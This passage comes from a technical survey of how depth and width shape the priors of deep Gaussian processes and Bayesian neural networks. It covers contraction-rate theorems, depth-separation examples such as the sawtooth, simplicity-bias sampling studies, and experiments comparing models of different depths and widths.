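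If the components at one stage of the true function depend on t variables each and have β derivatives, that stage contributes the rate n^(−b/(2b+t)), where b is β multiplied by the smoothness of every later stage that has less than one derivative. The slowest stage determines the overall rate. In a generalized additive function, h and the gᵢ have t = 1 and b = 1, which gives n^(−1/3). The sum in the middle depends on all d variables but is infinitely smooth, so it is never the slowest stage. If h had only half a derivative, b would drop to ½ for both h and the gᵢ, and the rate would be n^(−1/4).

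Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber proved that their posterior contracts at this rate up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly minimax, even though the prior doesn't fix the true structure in advance. They also proved that the posterior concentrates on structures that are no more complex than necessary. The component GPs can be standard ones, including truncated wavelet series with Gaussian coefficients. A wavelet GP on all ten inputs at once can't do better than n^(−1/12), but wavelet GPs reach n^(−1/3) when they are used for the one-variable pieces of a composition. Both cases use the same kind of GP, so the advantage comes from the composition and its structure.

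This prior is far from a random neural network. It keeps only GP draws that stay between −1 and 1 and lie close to functions with a known bound on their derivatives, which prevents wild compositions. Its weights on the structures depend on n and include a penalty of exp(−exp(exp(s))) for a structure with s nodes. The theorem on structures places the posterior on those with at most log(2 log n) nodes. A generalized additive function of ten inputs needs 22 nodes in this scheme, and log(2 log n) reaches 22 only when n has more than 700 million digits. If the number of nodes has a known limit, the triple exponential is unnecessary, but the sampler still has to search a huge set of structures. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber call their analysis a "proof of concept".

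### How far the argument reaches

The lower bound concerns the worst function in the class, which changes with n, so a GP may still learn a fixed function quickly. For example, if h is the identity, a GP whose kernel is a sum of one-variable kernels reaches n^(−1/3), so the difficulty comes from not knowing the outer function h.

The spikes are also artificial targets. At the smallest n that the explicit bound covers for ten inputs, there are 1,024 of them, each a quarter of a unit high. Each fills so little of its cube that its root-mean-square size over the whole input space is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so missing one would matter in few applications. The target in the wavelet bound is less artificial: a function of x₁ + … + x_d with equally large wavelet coefficients all over the cube, though it too gets finer detail as n grows.

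The theorem does not cover learned features. Giordano and colleagues mention a common procedure that first learns a map from the inputs to a few features and then applies GP regression to those features. The proof does not apply there, because the target may no longer be a generalized additive function of the new features. Trained networks of ordinary width are more like this procedure than like a GP with a fixed kernel.

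The upper bound shows that some deep prior learns at the best rate, but the proof depends on the calibrated prior. The proof doesn't apply to a standard random network with a few narrow layers, even though such a network converges to a deep GP as its other layers widen.

### Priors that need less tuning

Later work removed much of the calibration. In *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes*, Castillo and Randrianarisoa (2024) make every component a squared-exponential GP of all its inputs, instead of drawing which variables each component uses. They multiply each input by a random scale from the horseshoe distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a heavy tail.

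When an input's scale is close to zero, the function hardly varies with that input. For a function that depends on one input and has one derivative, with n = 10⁶, their first theorem uses a scale of 100 for the relevant input and 0.001 for each irrelevant one. The horseshoe prior makes both kinds of scale reasonably probable, and the posterior favors the appropriate kind for each input.

Castillo and Randrianarisoa proved that this deep GP contracts at nearly the minimax rate over compositional classes, without knowing the smoothness or the structure. Depth and width can be random, or fixed at values that are too large. This setup is much closer to practice, where deep GPs usually have two or three layers and free length scales. Castillo and Randrianarisoa expect similar results for ordinary exponential distributions on the scales when the number of inputs is fixed. The horseshoe performs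 better when the number of inputs grows with n.

Most of these results are for tempered posteriors, which raise the likelihood to a power below one, such as ½. Tempering simplifies the proofs. With Gaussian noise, a power of ½ is equivalent to doubling the assumed noise variance. A tempered posterior contracts at rate ε if the prior probability of functions within about ε of the truth is at least exp(−Cnε²) for some constant C. For n = 10⁶ and ε = 0.01, nε² is 100, so this probability can be as small as exp(−100C). Castillo and Randrianarisoa extended their results to ordinary posteriors by adding a particular prior on the noise variance.

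*Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, by Castillo and Egels (2024), does the same for actual networks. Their ReLU networks have slightly more than log n hidden layers of √n units each. Every weight is an independent draw from a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, multiplied by a tiny factor. The tempered posterior adapts to both smoothness and compositional structure at nearly the minimax rate, without a random architecture or weights set exactly to zero.

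For n = 10⁶, the factor is below 10⁻⁸², while the network has more than ten million weights. A random draw from this prior is practically the zero function, so we can't tell from typical draws how fast the prior learns. The heavy tails matter when fitting the data requires a weight of ordinary size. Under a Cauchy distribution scaled by 10⁻⁸³, a weight of 1 has a log-density of about −192. Under a Gaussian with the same scale, it is about −10¹⁶⁵. With the Cauchy prior, the posterior can therefore include a limited number of large weights and keep the others near zero.

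The logarithmic factors in these guarantees are also large. For a generalized additive function, the rate of Castillo and Egels is slightly worse than n^(−1/3) log n, which is 0.14 at n = 10⁶. The lower bound for GPs with ten inputs is 0.023 at that sample size, and ignoring constants, the guarantee falls below the bound only at about n = 10³⁰. The actual errors may be much smaller than the guarantee, but the theorems alone don't show an advantage over the best GP at any realistic sample size.

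### Gaussian weights and the role of heavy tails

Networks with independent Gaussian weights were harder to analyse. The known networks that approximate smooth functions efficiently had either mostly zero weights or weights that grow without limit, and a Gaussian prior makes both very improbable. In *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors on the weights*, Kong and Kim (2024) constructed approximating networks whose weights are neither sparse nor large, and used them to prove nearly minimax rates for smooth functions with fully connected ReLU and leaky ReLU networks under this prior.

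The width in their construction depends on the smoothness of the target. With ten inputs, one derivative and n = 10⁶, it is of order 300 units per layer. Castillo and Egels note that this approach adapts to unknown smoothness by making the width random. GPs also learn smooth functions at the minimax rate, so the result for smooth functions is not by itself evidence for depth. But *Leveraging tails for adaptation* (Agapiou, Castillo and Egels, 2026) reports that such networks also adapt to compositional structure if a tuning parameter is estimated or randomised.

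Agapiou and colleagues ask how much heavy tails achieve on their own. They study coefficients with density proportional to exp(−|t|^p/p), which is Gaussian for p = 2 and has heavier tails for smaller p. In a series prior whose smoothness α exceeds the true smoothness β, the contraction rate for functions of one variable is

n^(−β/(2β + 1 + p(α − β))).

With β = 1 and α = 2, this rate is n^(−1/5) for the Gaussian and n^(−1/4) for p = 1. It gets close to the minimax rate n^(−1/3) as p approaches zero. For p ≤ 1, they proved that the posterior can't do better in the worst case.

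Their result is similar for shallow ReLU networks whose kinks lie on a fixed grid and whose output weights alone are random. With about n units and p = 2/log n, the tempered posterior adapts without tuning to any smoothness up to two derivatives. The table below gives the average errors of the posterior mean in simulations with n = 4,000, one input, β = 1 and about √n units. The weight scale depends on the true smoothness in the middle column but not in the last.

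| Tail exponent p | Series prior | Shallow network, tuned scale | Shallow network, untuned scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 0.074 | 0.211 | 0.902 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.108 | 0.347 |
| ½ | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| ¼ | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.050 |

The last column is unfair to the Gaussian prior, because all four rows use the same small scale and only heavy-tailed priors can compensate for that. A Gaussian with a larger scale would have done better. The series prior gives a fairer comparison, and with it the benefit of heavier tails levels off at p = ½.

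Agapiou and colleagues connect these results to depth through the tails of random networks. A Gaussian network with L hidden layers has tails with p = 2/(L + 1), so p = ¼ corresponds to seven hidden layers. On this view, their shallow prior summarises a deep Gaussian network, and the improvement at small p suggests that depth helps in the same way. They call the link informal because it ignores the dependence between units.

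The analogy also weakens with width, because the heavy tails of a Gaussian network fade as it widens, while the independent heavy-tailed weights in the shallow prior keep their tails at any width. It is therefore weakest for networks much wider than the target requires, which are the ones Agapiou and colleagues most want to explain. As of June 2026, they knew of no contraction theorem for such networks with Gaussian weights.

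## Sampling random networks and measuring the functions they compute

The best-known argument for depth is that some functions need far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one. Theorems that prove this are called depth-separation results. We can't infer from them alone which functions a random network is likely to compute, so other researchers have sampled networks at random and measured the functions they compute.

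### Functions that are cheap only with depth

The standard example is a sawtooth. Take the tent function T, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two ReLU units compute it on this interval:

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

Applying the tent map T to its own output doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, because each piece of the inner function covers T's whole input range. After L applications, the graph has 2^L pieces. Each unit in a shallow ReLU network adds at most one kink, so a shallow network needs 2^L − 1 units to produce the same graph. For L = 20, that is 1,048,575 units, compared with 40 in a network with 20 hidden layers of two units each.

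Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that a shallower network can need far more units even to approximate a deep network's function. With k = 20 in the theorem, a ReLU network with 24,012 units in 16,008 layers computes a function that no ReLU network with up to 20 layers and about a million units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. (These counts include the output layer.) The proof counts how often a function crosses the value ½, because extra layers multiply the number of crossings while extra units in a layer only add to it.

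Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a function that networks with two hidden layers can approximate with far less width than networks with one (they call these "3-layer" and "2-layer" networks). The function depends almost entirely on the length of the input vector. In the deeper network, the first hidden layer can compute the square of each coordinate and the second can apply a function of one variable to the sum, which requires a width that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs d. With one hidden layer, the error stays above a fixed constant unless the width grows exponentially with d.

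A shallow network needs exponential width to approximate the target because each unit varies along only one direction, so its Fourier transform lies on a single line through the origin. The target has high-frequency energy in every direction, and in high dimensions it takes exponentially many lines to cover those directions. The proof works for practically any activation, even one chosen separately for each unit to suit the target. So the activations designed to let an infinitely wide shallow network copy a deep kernel don't remove the need for exponential width here.

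### Why random weights miss the sawtooth

A depth-separation theorem shows that some setting of a deep network's weights computes a given function. The function's prior probability depends on what share of all weight settings compute something close to it, and we can bound that share for the sawtooth.

If a ReLU network has one input and independent Gaussian weights and biases, and each weight has variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, then the squared slope of the output at any input averages 2 across random draws, whatever the width and depth. A function that stays within ¼ of the 20-fold sawtooth has to rise or fall by at least ½ on each of about a million pieces. Its total rise and fall is at least 2¹⁹, so its squared slope averages at least 2³⁸ over the interval. By Markov's inequality, at most 2/2³⁸ of draws are that steep, which is fewer than one in 100 billion. The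 true probability is surely much smaller. Adding layers lets a network build the sawtooth with far fewer units, but it doesn't raise this bound.

Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), notes that the k-fold sawtooth has a maximum slope of exactly 2^k, so a statistical analysis based on slopes can erase the benefit of depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) similarly notes that if we measure a network's complexity by a norm of its weights instead of its number of units, the complexity of the sawtooth grows exponentially with L even for deep networks, and there is "little or no benefit from depth".

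The sawtooth construction is also fragile. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to a sawtooth network's weights and biases, and most of the teeth disappeared.

### Counting linear regions

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes one linear function on each. With a single input, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth for certain weights, such as those that produce a sawtooth. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in random networks, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units. In their experiments on whole lines, the number of regions was very close to the number of units.

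A random network with three hidden layers of 32 units therefore has about 96 regions along a line. It can have at most 33³ = 35,937, because each unit can split each existing piece at most once, so each layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most 33. In a plane, the predicted number is 96²/2 = 4,608. A shallow network with 96 units has almost the same number, 4,657, if no two of its boundary lines are parallel and no three meet at a point.

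A unit adds a boundary wherever its weighted sum crosses zero and the unit switches on or off. The sum can cross zero many times only if it swings up and down over a large range, or over a small range that the bias happens to fall inside. Random weights rarely produce either, so a unit adds about the same number of boundaries whichever layer it is in.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extended the bound to any number of inputs. The bound's constant depends on the slopes inside the network, which stay moderate if the depth is small compared with the width. Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training and found that the number stayed within a small factor of its initial value, even when a network had to memorise random labels.

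Two priors can have the same average number of regions and still differ. In a shallow network, practically every draw has the same number of regions, while in a deeper one the number varies, and Hanin and Rolnick suspect that the effect of depth appears in this variation. The count also doesn't measure how sharply the function bends at each boundary, so it doesn't reveal that draws from a very deep ReLU prior are almost constant.

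### How often each Boolean function appears

With binary inputs and outputs, we can record the whole function. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 40 units, replaced each output with 1 if it was positive and 0 otherwise, and recorded the resulting string. They did this up to 10 billion times.

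A few functions came up again and again, and the r-th most common one had a probability of about 1/(89r). If all functions were equally likely, even a single repeat would be practically impossible. The common functions were also simple, as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct phrases that a compression algorithm needs to build up the string. The highest probability among functions of a given complexity fell exponentially as that complexity rose.

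In a separate test, Valle Pérez and colleagues varied only the depth. They used zero, one, two, five and eight hidden layers of 40 units, with a million draws for each depth. Complex functions became more common from zero hidden layers to two, and less common after that. They attribute the initial rise to expressivity. A network without hidden layers (a perceptron) can compute only a tiny fraction of the 2¹²⁸ functions, while one with two hidden layers of this width can compute nearly all of them.

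Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, used a cruder measure, entropy, which depends only on the balance between zeros and ones. It is 1 if half the outputs are ones and 0 if all outputs are equal. They proved that a perceptron with seven inputs and no bias is equally likely to output 0, 1, 2, … or 127 ones across the 128 possible inputs. A string of 128 coin tosses, by contrast, almost always has between 40 and 90 ones. For a smaller example, take a perceptron with two inputs whose weights have sizes a > b. The four equally likely choices of sign give 3, 2, 1 and 0 ones.

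Their main theorem is that in infinitely wide ReLU networks without biases, each added layer lowers the average entropy on any set of inputs, unless all the inputs already have correlation 1. With biases, the theorem requires either a large bias variance or enough layers. Entropy falls because of the rise in correlations described earlier. Two inputs whose outputs have correlation cos θ get different labels with probability θ/π. For perpendicular inputs, this probability falls from 50% without hidden layers to 40%, 34% and 29% with one, two and three. In simulations with 64 units per layer, deeper networks more often gave every input the same label.

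The two studies seem to disagree about the first layers because one measures entropy and the other measures Lempel-Ziv complexity. The string 010101… has the highest possible entropy but is very easy to compress. A perceptron produces many balanced strings of this kind, so adding hidden layers can lower the average entropy while raising the average Lempel-Ziv complexity.

### Depth pushes a ReLU network in two directions

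Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 draws per setting and inputs of ±1. With ReLU units, one function made up more than 10% of the draws. With erf, an S-shaped activation similar to tanh, repeats became rarer as the weight variance increased, and at a variance of 4 no function appeared twice.

They explained this with the spectrum of the NNGP kernel. On binary inputs, the eigenfunctions are products of inputs, such as x₁ or x₂x₅x₆, and the number of factors (the degree) measures complexity. For the ReLU network, the constant function accounted for more than 80% of the variance. For an erf network with 32 layers, a weight variance of 4 and no biases, the eigenvalues were equal for all odd degrees and zero for even degrees. Each layer of this network multiplies small correlations by about 0.85, so hardly any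 correlation is left after 32 layers. Opposite inputs always get opposite labels, and all 2⁶⁴ functions with this symmetry are equally likely.

No choice of activation or depth makes these kernels favour complexity outright. Yang and Salman proved that the eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. Apart from differences between odd and even degrees, such a prior can therefore get no further from simplicity than white noise.

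They also computed spectra for 128 inputs and up to 128 layers. The higher the degree, the more layers it took to maximise that degree's share of the variance, and beyond this optimal depth the share fell again. This was true of both activations, although the effect was much stronger for erf. It may seem to contradict the finding that deeper ReLU networks are simpler, but both are true of the same kernel. With many inputs, the share of degree k is the coefficient of ρ^k in the kernel's power series. For ReLU networks without biases, this gives the following shares:

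| Hidden layers | Constant | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 13.8% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 20.0% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Adding layers moves variance from the linear and quadratic parts into the constant part and higher-degree parts. A typical sampled function gets closer to a constant, but the part that still varies gets more complex. Terms of degree 3 and above make up 3% of the non-constant variance with one hidden layer, 13% with two and 22% with three. Whether depth "favours simple functions" in a ReLU network therefore depends on whether the complexity measure counts the constant part.

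### Activation and weight scale

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many more architectures. They evaluated random networks with two inputs on a 64 × 64 grid, which turns each function into a grey image. They scored the images by average Fourier frequency, average order in a series of Chebyshev polynomials, and Lempel-Ziv complexity. The three scores were closely correlated.

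ReLU networks had low complexity scores at every depth and weight scale. With more layers or larger weights, complexity rose slightly in GELU, Swish and SELU networks and sharply in tanh, Gaussian and sine networks. Width did not affect complexity. The differences between activation functions broadly fit the three regimes that Di Lillo and colleagues derived from the kernel's slope.

Other components mattered as much as the activation. Residual connections kept complexity near the lowest levels for all activations at every depth. Multiplying the outputs of units together made even ReLU networks compute more complex functions as depth increased.

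The ReLU scores hardly changed with depth, whereas the Boolean studies found a clear shift towards simple functions. Much of this difference probably comes from how the studies treated a function's constant part. Teney and colleagues divided each function's own range into ten levels before computing its Lempel-Ziv score, so a function that varies between 5.00 and 5.01 scores the same as one with the same shape that varies between −1 and 1. The Boolean experiments would count the first function as a constant because it is positive everywhere.

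They also sampled 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers by default. The sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing the activation function with tanh or sine made them more complex, and switching to ReLU made them simpler. Greater depth magnified these differences.

For tanh networks, the scale of the weights can determine whether depth makes the prior different in kind. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues again used seven binary inputs and sampled 100 million tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units. They kept the depth fixed and raised the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8, which moves the network from the ordered regime to the chaotic regime.

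The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a single function fell about as fast as the number of functions grew, so all levels of complexity were about equally common among the draws. ReLU networks behaved almost the same way. At a standard deviation of 8, a simple function was still more probable than a complex one, but there were so many more complex functions that most draws were complex.

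So adding layers has no fixed effect on simplicity, and a random network with one hidden layer can compute complex functions. Teney and colleagues built one with sine units, gave each unit a fixed frequency, and drew the remaining weights at random. The resulting functions contained all frequencies at equal strength and looked like white noise.

### What sampling misses

A sample of 10 billion networks can't measure probabilities much below one in 10 billion. A function that appears once may be far rarer than that, so Valle Pérez and colleagues left such functions out of their plots. If their formula 1/(89r) holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, about four fifths of the total probability belongs to functions too rare for this sample to measure individually. For the chaotic tanh networks, Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function,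 but that still gives each a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 30 trillion draws.

The rare functions matter because a large dataset rules out nearly all the others. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the prior probability of real training labels by replacing the networks with their Gaussian process limits. This makes the calculation possible, but such estimates can show only the effects of depth that act through the kernel.

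The number of inputs is just as limiting. A grid with 64 values per input has 4,096 points for two inputs and about 10¹⁸ for ten. Valle Pérez and colleagues recorded the labels that random convolutional networks gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so the networks' functions are unknown on all other images. Kernel spectra can be calculated for many inputs, but only for infinitely wide networks. Even then, datasets are too small to reach most of the spectrum. Yang and Salman calculate that with 576 inputs there are about 5 × 10¹¹ independent functions of degree 5, while ImageNet, a very large image collection, has about 15 million examples.

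A sample of random networks describes gradient descent only if training picks functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability among those that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues found that this approximation is good for Boolean functions. When they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs of simple target functions, those with large initial weights made many more errors on the other 64. But Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance of trained weights was about a tenth of the variance in the priors they used, and that their error bounds became much worse when they used the smaller variance. They suggest that gradient descent may add its own bias towards functions that generalise well.

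## Fitting experiments that vary depth and width

Random draws show what a prior usually produces, but the fit to a large dataset can depend on functions that almost no draw resembles. Fitting models to data tests the prior on those functions too. However, an extra layer usually changes the prior's covariance, its non-Gaussian features and the difficulty of computing the posterior, so a deeper model's better score could come from any of these.

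### Deep GPs with the same mean and covariance

Pleiss and Cunningham designed an experiment that keeps the covariance fixed. They started from a deep GP of depth 3, f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), with two units in its first layer and eight in its second. The first layer has a squared-exponential kernel. The kernel of each later layer is an average of one-dimensional squared-exponential kernels, one for each unit of the layer below. They built shallower models by replacing random kernels with their expected values.

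With all scales set to 1, let q be the kernel of the second layer for one draw of f₁. Averaging the last layer's kernel over f₂ gives 1/√(3 − 2q), as in the earlier one-dimensional example, so a deep GP of depth 2 with this outer kernel has the same covariance as the original. Averaging over f₁ as well, which they did numerically, gives the kernel of an ordinary GP, or depth 1. All three priors have mean zero and the same covariance. They differ only in how much the kernel varies between draws. (The depth-2 model is also the limit of the depth-3 model as its second layer widens, so this experiment could equally be described as one about width.)

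They fitted the three models to six regression datasets with at most 1,000 training points each. They sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which avoids the simplified posteriors that most deep GP software relies on. The test log-likelihood in the table is the average log density a model assigns to a held-out measurement, so a gain of 0.1 means about 10% more density per measurement. The errors are root mean squared errors in units of the target's standard deviation.

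| Dataset | Training points | Log-likelihood, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Error, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 231 | −0.532 | −0.520 | −0.482 | 0.327 | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Boston | 378 | −0.890 | −0.684 | −0.609 | 0.643 | 0.480 | 0.426 |
| Energy | 576 | −0.477 | −0.434 | −0.383 | 0.267 | 0.183 | 0.169 |
| Concrete | 772 | −0.663 | −0.573 | −0.620 | 0.424 | 0.350 | 0.438 |
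| Power | 1,000 | −0.249 | −0.260 | −0.251 | 0.241 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| PolTele | 1,000 | −0.476 | −0.381 | −0.318 | 0.305 | 0.229 | 0.218 |

On four of the six datasets, both measures improve with every added layer. The largest gain in log-likelihood is on Boston, where the depth-3 model assigns a typical test measurement about a third more probability density than the ordinary GP does. Most of the reduction in error comes from the first added layer. On Yacht, Boston, Energy and PolTele, increasing the depth from 1 to 2 cuts the error by 25% to 31%, and increasing it to 3 cuts the error by a further 5% to 11%.

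Depth doesn't help on Power. On Concrete, the third layer undoes much of the gain in log-likelihood, and the error ends up slightly above that of the ordinary GP. The prior may not match the data, but the cause could also be a sampling problem. The depth-3 model has ten hidden functions, so with 772 training points the sampler has to explore 7,720 hidden values, compared with 1,544 at depth 2. It drew 500 samples after 500 warm-up steps at both depths.

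Pleiss and Cunningham chose the length scales and variances that maximise the ordinary GP's marginal likelihood, then used the same values in the deeper models. This favours the ordinary GP, so the gains from depth might be larger if each model were tuned separately. But the log-likelihoods have no error bars, and some of the test sets are tiny. Yacht has about 46 test points, and the total gain in log-likelihood from depth 1 to depth 3 is only 2.3, which one or two points could produce. On Boston, which has about 76 test points, the total gain is 21.

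This is the best evidence that depth can help through something other than the covariance, at least on small datasets. But it doesn't test whether a deep model's covariance is good, because the ordinary GP has the same covariance.

### Narrow layers in Bayesian models

Pleiss and Cunningham also varied the width of a depth-2 deep GP on the same six datasets. The covariance is the same at every width because the model's outer kernel is an average over units. The best width was usually 2, and test log-likelihood fell almost steadily toward the limiting GP's score as the layer widened.

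Width 2 may have beaten width 1 only because of the sampler. With exact inference, no model can predict data better on average than the one whose prior generated the data. To check the sampler against this fact, Pleiss and Cunningham generated data from deep GPs of widths 1, 2, 4 and 8, then fitted models of all four widths to each dataset. The width-1 models did much worse than the others even on data from a width-1 prior, so their posterior samples must have been poor.

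The other three widths predicted one another's data about equally well, which suggests that priors of width 2 and width 8 are hard to tell apart on data that either could plausibly have generated. Narrow layers probably do better on the real datasets because those data are unusual under the limiting GP, for example because they change sharply in some regions and not in others.

For Bayesian ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the covariance also stays the same at every width. Their test log-likelihood usually peaked at 8 to 16 hidden units, the same widths at which their kernels fitted the training data best. With two hidden layers, the best width was at most eight units per layer, but the covariance then changes with width, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

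A network with one hidden layer also outperformed its own Gaussian limit, so a prior can benefit from being non-Gaussian without a second hidden layer.

### Trained networks and weight decay

Pleiss and Cunningham then looked for the same pattern in networks trained by gradient descent. An L2 penalty, also called weight decay, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. The weights that minimise the penalised loss are the most probable ones given the training data and a Gaussian prior. In their setup, a penalty constant λ with n training examples corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(λn) per weight. With 50,000 examples, λ = 10⁻⁵ gives a variance of 2, and λ = 10⁻⁸ gives 2,000.

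Pleiss and Cunningham trained networks with two hidden layers on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. With the larger penalties, accuracy peaked at a width of about 1,000 and then fell. With the smallest penalties, widening the network often improved accuracy and otherwise reduced it little, if at all. They suggest that a prior variance of 2,000 is too unreasonable for the Bayesian interpretation to apply. But the weakly penalised networks tended to be more accurate overall, so this experiment gives no practical reason to prefer narrow networks.

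On CIFAR-10, they trained residual networks with 8 and 14 layers, using a fixed weight penalty of 10⁻⁴. Both depths did best at widths between 500 and 1,000. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training and so cancels the overall scale of the weights below it. This makes a penalty on that scale hard to interpret as a prior over functions. They also used the same training settings for every width and acknowledge that other settings might give a different result.

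Training can have a large effect of its own. In *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018), the best convolutional ReLU network without pooling had a CIFAR-10 test error of 24.8% when trained with a large learning rate. With a small learning rate, the best error was 33.3%, close to the 32.9% of the corresponding infinitely wide GP. Both networks classified every training image correctly. A Bayesian posterior has no learning rate, so the choice of prior alone can't explain the gap of more than eight percentage points.

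In the same comparison, whether the finite or infinite network did better depended on the architecture. The infinitely wide fully connected GP had a lower error than the trained fully connected network (41.1% against 45.5%), but with convolutions and pooling, the trained network had the lower error (14.9% against 22.6%). Depth was one of the settings tuned on validation data, so these results don't show how much depth contributed.

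### Which bottleneck widths the data favour

Agrawal and colleagues experimented with networks that had one narrow layer, the bottleneck, with one infinitely wide layer before it and a varying number after it. They compared bottleneck widths and network depths by marginal likelihood.

| Dataset | Task | Best bottleneck width | Best number of wide layers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | Tell two interlocked rings apart, from 120 points in three dimensions | 1,024 | 1 |
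| Iris | Identify three species of flower | 8 | 5 |
| Boston | Predict house prices | 64 | 7 |

The result for Rings is hardly evidence for a bottleneck, because at a width of 1,024 the formula given earlier puts the kurtosis of an output at about 3.01, so the prior is almost Gaussian. The narrowest optimum is on Iris, the only one of the three tasks with several outputs. A bottleneck makes outputs dependent, which plausibly helps on Iris because the three species labels exclude one another, but one dataset can't confirm this explanation.

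These log marginal likelihoods sum the log predictive density of each measurement given the ones before it, starting with the first, which the model predicts from no data. They therefore measure how well the prior works at every sample size up to n, including very small ones. A test score depends only on predictions made after seeing all the training data, so the two measures can favour different widths. Agrawal and colleagues also tuned the variances of the weights, biases and noise for each architecture on the same data they used to compute the likelihoods.

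The likelihood of a bottleneck network is an average over draws of the bottleneck, and it was estimated from 1,000 random draws. The logarithm of such an estimate is too low on average, especially when the likelihood varies a lot between draws. That variation occurs mostly when the bottleneck is narrow, so the error probably makes narrow bottlenecks look worse than they are. With an infinitely wide bottleneck, every draw gives the same likelihood, so there is no such error.

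For Rings and Boston, the best number of wide layers tended to fall as the bottleneck widened. This fits the theory, since a narrow bottleneck keeps a deep ReLU network's output dependent on the input.

### Fixed kernels of different depths

If all the hidden layers are infinitely wide, the posterior has an exact formula, so sampling and gradient descent can't distort comparisons between depths. Bietti and Bach used this limit to compare ReLU kernels with one to four hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They trained on 50,000 images, used another 10,000 to choose the amount of regularisation, and averaged the test accuracy over five random splits.

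| Kernel and dataset | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP, MNIST | 98.60% | 98.67% | 98.66% | 98.65% |
| NTK, MNIST | 98.49% | 98.53% | 98.49% | 98.46% |
| NNGP, Fashion-MNIST | 90.75% | 90.87% | 90.89% | 90.88% |
| NTK, Fashion-MNIST | 90.65% | 90.62% | 90.55% | 90.50% |

For the NNGP kernel on MNIST, the accuracies of the best and worst depths differ by seven images out of 10,000. Bietti and Bach attribute the slightly lower accuracy of one hidden layer to its lack of odd functions when there are no biases. Otherwise, depth makes almost no difference, as expected for kernels whose eigenvalues decay at the same rate. For the NTK on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy falls slightly with every added layer. Bietti and Bach suggest that this may be due to accumulated rounding errors or changes in the constants of the decay.

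Their tests on artificial data show how a computational limit can look like a difference between kernels. They drew inputs from a sphere in four dimensions and used kernel regression to learn several targets, including a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a cap. When they allowed very weak regularisation, all the kernels learned at similar rates. When they set a higher minimum for regularisation, to imitate limited optimisation, the NTK and the Laplace kernel could do better on large samples, because their eigenvalues decay more slowly and they can fit fine detail without such weak regularisation.

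Lee and colleagues, who proved the Gaussian limit with layers widened one at a time, tested a larger range of depths in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017). For each size of training set, they chose the depth and the variances of weights and biases on validation data. On MNIST, the best ReLU kernel had ten hidden layers at one training size, with a test accuracy of 94.85%, and a single hidden layer at another, with 98.75%. (The two accuracies come from different amounts of data, so the gap between them says nothing about depth.)

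On CIFAR-10, the selected depth also depended on the activation, although the accuracy hardly did. At one training size, the best ReLU kernel had three hidden layers and the best tanh kernel had ten, with accuracies of 44.5% and 44.3%. The weight and bias variances mattered more consistently, with the best kernels lying close to the line between the ordered and chaotic phases. A deep kernel needs suitable variances to work well, but even then it isn't reliably better than a shallow one.

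A 2020 study by Lee and colleagues compared finite and infinite networks directly. Pleiss and Cunningham cite it among several studies in which infinite-width models sometimes predicted better than finite ones. They also cite studies in which the infinite models performed worse on harder tasks.

Increasing depth instead of width can also give a Gaussian limit. *Neural Network Gaussian Processes by Increasing Depth* (2021) compares a kernel from a tanh network of depth 200, with as many units per layer as there were classes, to one from a tanh network with a single hidden layer of 200 units. Their accuracies on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were comparable. But both models are ordinary GPs with fixed kernels, so the comparison can't show any effect of a random kernel.

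All these kernels are fully connected, unlike the convolutional kernels described earlier, in which a second nonlinear layer clearly improved accuracy.

### Approximate posteriors in larger deep GPs

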